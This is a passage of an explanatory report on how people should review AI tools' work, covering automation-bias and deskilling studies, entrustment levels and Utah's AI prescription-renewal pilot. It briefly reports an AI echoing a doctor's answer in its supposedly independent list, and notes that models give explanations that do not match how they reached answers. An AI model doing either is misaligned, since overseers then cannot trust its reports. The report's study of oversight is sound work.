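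The evidence doesn't show that a firm with an excellent tool should stop reviewing its work. In most of these trials, all the relevant information was written down, so doctors couldn't use what they would learn by examining a patient or ringing a colleague. The marking may also favour AI. Wu and colleagues' automatic grader counted an action as omitted unless the plan stated it, and a busy doctor may not write down advice that they would give anyway.

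Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the reviewer's 39 new errors are false alarms that a phone call can settle, and the 24 corrections include break clauses worth £50,000 each, the review is still worth doing. The doctors and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes, and Wu and colleagues calculate that doctors who added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the model.

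Reviewers should therefore not override a strong tool on a hunch. The firm could let a lawyer change an entry only if they can point to words in the lease that contradict it, or to a fact the tool didn't have, and send the remaining disagreements to a second lawyer. Sánchez reports a similar recommendation for doctors, who should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a tool's advice on grounds other than that the tool gave it. The firm can also measure f by giving reviewers a batch of entries it knows to be correct and counting how many they change.

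### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even a good reviewer may lose skill without practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* called the results the first real-world data that might indicate loss of skill from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy.

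The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI and found no significant loss (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

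| | Poland (2025) | Norway (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When researchers measured unaided skill | While the doctors used AI on other patients | After the doctors stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
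| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9% and 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the one found in Poland, but a smaller loss remains possible. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. The average also combines gains and losses, since six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start.

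In a three-year Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors kept up their detection rates without AI. They defend that finding in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) but urge caution. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors might have improved anyway over that time. Early training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. The Minnesota students also did better unaided after using AI, though over a much shorter time.

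So it is too early to say that AI erodes professional skill in general. If the Polish finding is right, though, it matters for reviewers who also use AI. Those doctors did worse without AI while still using it on other patients, and a lawyer who uses a tool all week and then reads a random sample unaided on Friday is in the same position. Suppose the lawyer's catch rate falls from 60% to 47%, a drop of about a fifth, as in the Polish study. A clean sample of 300 leases would look the same as before, but it would be consistent with about 40 wrong leases in the sale, up from 31.

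### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most common advice to reviewers is to form their own view before looking at the tool's. Everett and colleagues tested this order by randomly assigning 70 doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after writing their own. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

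That result is only weak evidence against the advice, because the AI in this trial was usually right, so doctors gained by relying on it. The researchers planted no errors to test what happens when it is wrong. The trial also found a problem with having the doctor go first. The system received the doctor's answer before producing its own, and seemed to copy it. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, against 3% when the AI went first. A firm that wants two opinions should keep the lawyer's answer out of the tool until the tool has finished.

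Committing to an answer before seeing the tool's is not enough to protect reviewers from its errors. The dermatologists all did this, and they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

Sources and explanations do not always help reviewers. The citations in that study helped doctors accept good advice but also made them more likely to accept bad advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment in radiology, neither a model's standard answer nor its list of possible diagnoses made doctors significantly more accurate than doctors with no advice. Chanda and colleagues propose that tools should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, but they did not test this in their study.

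Warnings have been more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six written cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

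This is probably the most promising result so far, because a firm could add such a warning to every entry at little cost. But the doctors got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. Other models may also detect an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one a model makes naturally. Models tend to share their natural errors, so three models might all show green on a badly drafted old lease even if the entry is wrong.

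None of these trials tested two other popular remedies, limiting each reviewer's caseload and planting known errors in live work. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice even though they had plenty of time, but a caseload limit still seems sensible. It would matter more at a firm that has cut reviewers' hours because the tool is meant to save time. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies that measured time and found that doctors with a language model were no faster overall.

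Planted errors are useful for measurement even if they don't make anyone more alert. If the law firm slips 40 wrong entries into the lease table and the reviewer finds 24, the firm has its own estimate of d, 60%, and can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 45% and 75%. The planted errors should include missing clauses as well as wrong rents, because a reviewer may be good at catching one and bad at catching the other. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the partner signs.

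### Questioning the person who used the tool

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, want supervisors to examine how a trainee reached a conclusion with AI, as well as whether it is right. They worry that trainees may lose skills, never develop them, or learn bad habits from flawed output. Ethical Psychology's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) summarises their method, DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation.

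Suppose a trainee has used the lease tool on a lease from 1974 and reports that the tenant can't leave early.

1. **Diagnosis**: The partner asks what the trainee made of the lease before the tool's answer comes into the discussion. Then the partner asks what the trainee typed into the tool, and whether its answer changed their mind.
2. **Evidence**: The trainee has to show which words support the conclusion. They also have to explain how the tool might have reached its answer and where it tends to go wrong, for instance on old drafting.
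3. **Feedback**: The partner helps the trainee to see what they didn't know and how they handled the tool.
4. **Teaching**: The partner fills the gap, perhaps by explaining the old use of "determine".
5. **AI recommendation**: The partner decides how the trainee should use the tool from now on. They might use it alone on modern leases, but only under supervision on old ones.

Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives the AI defined tasks and keeps the central judgement, while a "cyborg" goes back and forth with it at every step. They prefer the centaur style for high-risk work. In the lease sale, the tool would extract the rents and a lawyer would decide what counts as an unusual right.

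The method is a proposal for teaching, and its effect on errors is unproven. It does address a problem exposed by the dermatology study, in which doctors could abandon a right answer with a click. A trainee who has to defend such a change aloud may notice that clause 14 doesn't say what the tool claims. A partner couldn't discuss 2,000 leases this way, but discussing five on which the trainee agreed with the tool would take about an hour. That would give the partner a fair idea of whether the trainee had been reading the leases or only the tool's answers.

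## Giving a tool more freedom and taking it back

A partner might let a trainee use the lease tool alone on modern leases but only under supervision on old ones. Medical educators call this an entrustment decision, in which a supervisor supervises a delegate less closely on a given task because the delegate has done it well so far. Hospitals have fairly well-developed rules for entrusting work to junior doctors. In 2025 a group of educators proposed adapting those rules to AI, and Utah has since tried something similar with software that renews prescriptions.

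### Entrustment in medical training

The Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced the idea in 2005. Training programmes often rated junior doctors on general qualities such as communication and professionalism, but a good rating did not tell a supervisor whether to leave a particular doctor alone with a particular job. Ten Cate suggested dividing the work into tasks that a supervisor can hand over one at a time, which he called entrustable professional activities (EPAs). Admitting a patient with pneumonia could be one, and putting in a chest drain another. For each task, a trainee is at one of five levels:

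1. The trainee only observes.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task alone, with a supervisor who can come quickly.
4. The trainee does the task unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others who do it.

The same doctor might be at level 4 for pneumonia and level 2 for chest drains, and progress in one does not count towards the other.

Some entrustment decisions cover a single patient, as when a consultant tells a trainee to handle tonight's admission and call if anything looks odd. Others are formal and lasting, and usually rest on several supervisors' observations over weeks or months. Law firms make both kinds of decision about AI tools, often without noticing. A partner who skims the tool's output on a busy day has informally decided to trust it that day, and if nobody objects, skimming can become the firm's practice.

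Supervisors also consider character, because a skilled trainee who hides mistakes is more dangerous unsupervised than an average one who reports them. Researchers therefore often describe the grounds for trusting a trainee as ability, integrity and benevolence, terms they borrowed from management research.

### Whether software can have integrity or benevolence

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three tests to AI tools. The proposal concerns medical education, not the treatment of patients, and its examples include screening medical school applications and assessing the feedback that teachers give trainees. Before using AI for such a task, a school would assess how accurate the tool is (ability), how transparent and honest it is (integrity), and how well it fits ethical principles (benevolence). The school would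 then choose a level on an entrustment scale adapted for AI. Nobody has shown that schools make better decisions with this framework.

Ability applies easily to software because a firm can test it. Integrity also applies if it means that the tool's account of its work is accurate, which doesn't require the tool to be honest in the way a person is. The law firm can check whether the tool opened every lease it lists as read, whether the clauses it quotes exist, and whether the entries it marks as certain are right more often than the ones it marks as doubtful. These checks are worth making because a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

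Benevolence is harder to apply to a tool. A supervisor who knows that a trainee cares about patients can expect sensible behaviour in situations that no rule covers, but a firm would be unwise to count on a tool's good behaviour to fill gaps in its instructions. Developers train models to be careful and helpful, and testers can observe whether they are, but good behaviour in the tested situations is weak evidence about the untested ones. It is more useful to ask who chose the tool's settings and what they gain from them. For example, a vendor that charges for each completed lease has a reason to make its tool escalate less often.

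### What the AI in Utah may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a limited time so that a company can test a product the rule would block. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. The service started in January 2026. The state published the signed terms as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah could waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

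The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug and it is on an approved list of about 190 drugs. The listed drugs are mostly common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

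A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the treatment is working. The software recommends a renewal if the answers fit its guidelines, and escalates the case to a physician if they don't or if the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

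### Three phases of review

Schedule B of the agreement, in part 3C, sets out how physicians' review shrinks as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

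Phase one resembles level 2 of the entrustment scale, and phase three resembles level 4. Phase two is riskier than level 3, because the patient may have taken the pills before a physician reviews the case, whereas a level 3 supervisor is close enough to step in. As with Level III software in the medical billing scheme, treatment goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews.

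Two published accounts of the phases conflict with Part 3C. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but Part 3C specifies 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two, when Part 3C requires physicians to review every decision. The 10% figure is the top of the range for phase three.

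The state later changed how it counts the 250 prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. JD Supra's count is wrong for the agreement as signed but close to the current rule.

The new rule is better because, under the old one, the AI could have earned the freedom to renew blood thinners by handling 250 patients who took blood pressure pills. The new rule is also closer to entrustment, which a trainee earns task by task.

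Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The reports also include complaints, any harm the company knows of, and a random selection of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. No event automatically returns the AI to an earlier phase. The state can stop the pilot or negotiate new terms, whereas a hospital can simply put a trainee back under direct supervision.

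### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new interactions, and considers whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

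The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a physician was still approving every renewal in phase one. The officials in charge invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

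The reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension but a weaker one to the underlying objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can remove the check that made phase one safe.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the medical argument more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the AI with ordinary practice instead of with an ideal doctor. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests and gives each one little attention. Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. These comparisons are fair, but the office concedes that they have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing records matter most in long-term treatment, because the right dose may depend on last month's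 kidney test.

The office considered requiring either a free video appointment or access to the patient's health record for renewal, but decided that Doctronic should recommend these and record why patients decline. A requirement would have made renewals harder for people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate.

The board's concern about assessment evidently had some basis. The office reasoned in part that the approved list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results for three blood thinners on the list and a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposes a physician visit after about 90 days for all four drugs.

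The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch, so a tool's initial limits may need correcting even when they are set carefully.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%.

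| Per 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | about 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | about 4 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | about 2 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed that this was appropriate | about 19 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overcautious | about 9 |

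The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable".

They are reasonable for an early trial, but the 97% overstates the AI's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the extra review could raise the score but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approvals, they would probably have questioned some. Both physicians would have approved at most 91% of the renewals.

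Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They may have been fair, but their employer needs high agreement to move to phase two. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a symptom that mattered, the physician could agree with a wrong recommendation. If physicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias may also have raised agreement.

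Agreement also doesn't measure how well patients did. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that no serious safety incidents had been reported. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Physicians were checking every renewal before release, so one would expect no harm even from a mediocre tool. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

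The state has also begun an independent evaluation of the pilot. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, lists the evaluation alongside the claim that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The May results can't establish that claim if second physicians saw only the disputed cases. By early December 2026 the state appeared to have published no findings from the evaluation, so the main evidence for the AI's accuracy still comes from the company that sells it.

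### What 250 cases can support

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no serious error. By the 3/n rule, the AI could still be making serious errors in up to about 1.2% of renewals, or 120 in every 10,000. If physicians notice only 60% of serious errors, the limit rises to about 2%.

Another 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower the limit to 0.24%. Phase two therefore produces most of the evidence, but any mistakes found then will already have reached patients.

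A group can also include a dangerous drug that is rarely prescribed. Of 250 prescriptions for heart and blood pressure drugs, 80 might be for cholesterol pills and only one for flecainide. A clean record for the group would provide almost no evidence about flecainide, so removing that drug was more sensible than waiting for the count to reach 250.

The Doctronic agreement lists the measures that decide promotion, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, which is an odd criterion for a safety review. Utah's later pilots are stricter. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000. In pilots where AI starts a new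 treatment, such as a cream for mild acne, two physicians must approve every prescription at first. Such a pilot can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always block or escalate a request.

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall below all these thresholds, and its 97% rate would meet only the one for new treatments. A company that can decide how to count agreement after the results are in can therefore sometimes determine whether it passes.

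The rule on hard stops is the best designed of these. The state allows a tool no prescriptions to patients whom the rules exclude, and any such prescription is plainly an error. A threshold of 99% could count an ordinary difference of opinion against a tool, because two good doctors may disagree about whether to ask for another blood test.

### Who answers for a renewal

Each renewal carries a physician's name. In phase one, that physician or a colleague has looked at the case, but in the later phases the named physician may never have seen it. The state therefore promises in the agreement not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber. That is hard to reconcile with the office's answers to the public, which describe the licensing standards for the professionals responsible as "untouched". Each renewal still names a physician, but the state has in effect given up one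 of the main ways of holding that physician to account.

Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its rules now forbid companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming malpractice liability and require them to insure against it or cover it themselves.

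Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out the company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, also warns of "scope creep", meaning that a vendor may change a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. TechRepublic describes an analysis in the same journal that found meaningful safeguards in the pilot but limited evidence from before launch.

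Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Company staff co-wrote the study. More importantly, it tested the AI on patients with new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Good results on the first task don't justify letting the AI do the second unsupervised.

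According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools that work like clinicians need something like a licence, with common standards for when they are ready to practise. Utah is considering a version of this. The state's slides mention a "digital residency", in which an AI tool would train like a junior doctor, under state monitoring. A licence could protect patients more consistently than separate contracts do, but regulators would first have to agree on what a tool must be shown to do.

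### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it, seven months into the partnership. Utah's programme has since grown. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state announced them on 5 October, along with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the pilots on 9 October.

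Doctronic's twelve months ended later that month. The state could extend the pilot, but an extension was not automatic. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of an extension, an end to the pilot, or a move to phase two. It is unclear whether the AI is still renewing prescriptions, and there is no public evidence that it has ever done so without a physician's prior approval.

### Writing a rule for the lease tool

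The law firm could use Utah's experience to write its own rule for when the lease tool gets more freedom. It should set the standard before anyone sees the results. For break clauses, the standard might be that lawyers who don't work on the sale check 300 leases and find none the tool missed. For rents, the firm might accept up to three small errors in the same 300. The lawyers should read each lease before seeing the tool's answer, and nobody whose bonus depends on the tool should decide what counts as an error.

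As with certification, a tool that passes the test should get more freedom only for the kinds of lease and clause in the test. If the 300 leases contain only one option to buy the building, a lawyer should keep checking leases for such options.

The firm also needs to decide in advance what will make it take back the tool's freedom, and some events should be enough on their own. In Utah's pilots for new treatments, a severe injury to a patient, a data breach or a critical system failure immediately pauses the AI's independent work, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The firm's equivalent might be one missed break clause in a lease that the tool had reported as clear.

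Other problems show up only as a rising error rate. Suppose the firm accepts a 1% error rate for rents and checks 100 random entries a month. It could return to full checking whenever it finds a set number of errors.

| Errors that trigger full checking | Chance of a false alarm in a month if the rate is still 1% | Chance of a trigger in a month if the rate has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
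| 4 or more | 2% | 74% |

Three is probably the better choice, because a false alarm leads to some extra checking, while a missed deterioration could affect every opinion the firm signs that month. The firm should generally make it easier to restrict the tool than to give it more freedom.

A firm that takes freedom back from a tool should also review the tool's finished work, because full checking from then on won't correct earlier opinions. If the tool turns out to misread a certain form of lease, the firm should recheck every lease of that form since the last clean check, and tell the bank if a signed opinion was wrong.

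A new version of the tool should count as a new delegate, even if the vendor calls it a minor update, and so should a tool whose settings have changed. After the May results, Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Any additional approvals would come from cases the AI used to escalate, which are likely to be harder. The 91% agreement rate comes from cases the AI approved under the old settings, so it provides little evidence about the cases it escalated.

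A tool that changes monthly might never get past full review if every update meant starting again. To avoid this, the firm can have the vendor keep the old version available while the firm tests the new one. The firm runs both versions on the same 2,000 finished leases, which the software can do in an afternoon, and a lawyer reads only the leases where their answers differ. If there are 60 of those, the reading takes 30 hours. Where the answers match, any mistake the new version makes is one the old version also made, so the firm's earlier limit on the old version's error rate still covers it.

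## What review each level should require

Someone still has to sign off on a tool's work when the tool is given more autonomy. Regulators, professional bodies and financial firms take three broad approaches to how much a person should check first. Full checking means that a person checks every output against its source, whatever the tool's level. Proportionate review means that the amount of checking depends on the risk and on how reliable the tool has proved. System approval, which applies only at the highest levels, means that a person approves and monitors the system instead of checking each output.

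### The case for checking everything

The argument for full checking is that the partner who signs the opinion vouches for every statement in it, nobody can tell beforehand which statement is wrong, and the tool cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. So a person should compare each statement with its source. On this view, the level of autonomy affects only when the checking happens. At level 1 a trainee checks each answer as it arrives, and at level 5 somebody checks the whole job at the end.

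The High Court takes this view of legal research, and the FDA took the same view of Purolea's manufacturing documents. RICS staff argue more generally in an article that an AI output is not advice until a professional has judged it. One of their examples is a lease summary that misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. They also cite a public database that had collected more than 1,300 court cases involving AI hallucinations by early 2026. But they accept random checks instead of full checking for high-volume work.

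The obvious objection is the time required, which is 1,000 hours in the lease sale. A defender can reply that the bank wants a statement about every lease, and that a firm unwilling to read them all should sell a narrower statement.

Reviewers miss errors, as critics also point out, but they miss them under lighter review too. If the tool gets 20 of 2,000 leases wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the leases they read, reading all 2,000 leaves eight wrong, while reading a random 300 leaves about 18.

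A more serious problem is that reviewers doing full checking tend to check only what the tool wrote, so they miss whatever it left out. Full checking protects the bank only if someone reads the actual leases, which a policy of checking "all AI output" may not require.

### The case for matching review to risk

Supporters of proportionate review argue that a firm should use its limited review time where a check is likely to prevent the most harm. Some errors do far more harm than others, and a firm can measure a tool's reliability on at least some tasks. The FRC's guidance, the RICS standard and the American Bar Association's opinion all take roughly this approach.

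Garfield.Law, England's first AI-driven law firm, uses software to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised the firm after checking how it would control quality. The software cannot propose case law, where the risk of hallucination is high, and it takes a step only if the client approves. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the founder, Philip Young, was monitoring every document at launch and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

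The ban on case law removes a dangerous task, which often takes less work than reviewing it. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a builder owed £3,000 can tell whether a letter states the right sum but probably not whether it states the law correctly. Garfield's client is an approver in the level 4 sense, but someone with legal knowledge still has to review the work.

Proportionate review has two main weaknesses. A firm that rates its own risks saves money by rating them low, and "proportionate" is vague enough to justify almost any level of review. The FRC leaves each firm to decide what counts as a pass. A firm can partly address these weaknesses by setting its thresholds before it sees the results and having people who aren't working on the deal apply them.

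Disclosure also helps. Pullinger and Rowlands require surveyors to tell clients in writing, in advance, when and why they will use AI, and whether and how clients can opt out. In the lease sale, the client may be the seller, but the bank bears much of the risk. The opinion itself should therefore describe the checks, so that the bank will see the description.

### The case for approving the system

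In May 2026, financial regulators questioned whether checking outputs one at a time is a sound way to control AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. An earlier version of the article, which names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, in place of the Financial Stability Board, describes human oversight of individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Financial institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before AI.

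Financial firms have made similar points. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a June meeting of a public-private group on AI in finance. Members said that firms widely rely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested wargaming, in which testers try to anticipate bad outcomes and see how the system responds to unexpected data. The minutes state that these are members' views and do not indicate future policy. The firms would also save money if they needed fewer human checks.

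The regulators' argument is partly persuasive. A manager who controls the budget, the choice of tool and the testing can prevent more errors than a trainee checking entry 1,400 of a table. But the trainee's review can be inadequate and still be necessary. A firm could make one person responsible for the whole process and still have somebody read every lease.

The argument also applies less well to signed opinions than to banking. A bank that uses AI to screen a million card payments can count its mistakes, learn of many within days, and spread the losses across all its customers. The bank in the lease sale has one opinion on one portfolio, and monitoring works poorly there because a missed break clause may not come to light for years.

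Overall accountability can also be vague. Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that the FCA's published findings on firms' use of AI do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A senior manager who will take the blame has a strong reason to control the system, but may still not know which tests to run or how many errors to accept.

Proportionate review is the best default for signed opinions. Full checking is right where the law requires it, or where one missed error would make an important statement false. System approval suits steps where a firm can measure errors in advance, and where the remaining errors are small or likely to show up in a later check.

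### A table of levels and reviews

The table uses Feng and colleagues' five levels. No regulator has specified how much review each of these levels requires, so placing a requirement in a particular row is always a proposal. Cells that follow an existing rule or guidance name the field it comes from. The content of all other cells is a reasoned proposal.

| Level and what the tool does | Least review under full checking | Least review under proportionate review | Least review under system approval | Evidence needed to permit the level | What the signer can truthfully assert |
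|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator: answers one request at a time | Check each answer against its source (rule for English legal research) | Check every answer the opinion relies on | As for proportionate review | Staff understand the tool's limits and how it fails (rule for surveyors) | "We did the work with help from a tool." |
| 2, collaborator: does an agreed share | Check the tool's whole share | Check all costly items and part of the rest | As for proportionate review | A manual check of a smaller set (guidance for US lawyers summarising contracts) | "We did part of the work and checked the tool's part to the extent stated." |
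| 3, consultant: does the job and asks questions | Check every item, including those where the tool found nothing | Check a random sample (rule for surveyors' high-volume work), plus all costly or doubtful items | As for proportionate review | Tests on typical, unusual and difficult cases (guidance for UK auditors) | "We settled the questions the tool raised and checked its work to the extent stated." |
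| 4, approver: does the job and stops for approvals | As at level 3, including everything the tool settled between stops | As at level 3, plus a sample of what the tool rejected | Decide escalated cases and judge whether the overall result makes sense (guidance for selecting audit contracts) | As at level 3, plus proof that the tool stops when it should and that approvers catch planted errors | "We approved the decisions listed. The tool made the others." |
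| 5, observer: runs from start to finish | Check the whole job before signing | As at level 4, with a larger random sample | Approve the system beforehand and respond to alarms | As at level 4, plus monitoring and a rule for withdrawing freedom | "A system we tested did this work, with the error rates stated." |

The last column assumes that the signer does only the minimum that proportionate review requires or, at level 5, the minimum that system approval requires. A partner who runs the tool at level 5 and then reads all 2,000 leases can assert as much as one who worked at level 1.

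If the partner would be embarrassed to print the sentence from the last column in the opinion, the firm should check more of the work or lower the tool's level.

The surveyors' rule requires random samples, but the requirement to read all the costly items is this report's addition. The auditors' guidance applies to a tool that chooses contracts for further testing, so it does not show that system approval is enough for a final conclusion.

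### Attempts to assign tasks to levels

The fullest published scheme for audit comes from TCS, an Indian technology company that sells AI services. TCS divides an audit into a few hundred tasks and places each on its own five-level scale. The placements include:

- drafting engagement letters and working papers with an AI assistant (level 2)
- testing every journal entry, and reviewing contracts and leases for their accounting treatment, with a supervised agent (level 3)
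- monitoring recurring, low-risk controls with agents that run from end to end while people set goals and sample the results (level 4)
- human-led work with AI only as a tool (levels 1 and 2) for materiality, fraud risk, going concern and the opinion.

Materiality is the size an error must reach before it matters to readers of the accounts, and going concern is the question of whether the company can stay in business. TCS keeps humans in the lead on both because it believes professional judgement under auditing standards cannot be delegated.

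The scheme is most useful where it divides journal entry testing into four tasks. Ordinary audit software extracts the entries, and an agent scores them for risk. The auditor sets the criteria and decides which flagged entries to investigate, and an assistant helps write up the results. Assigning one level to the whole procedure would either underuse the agent or let it make decisions that belong to the auditor.

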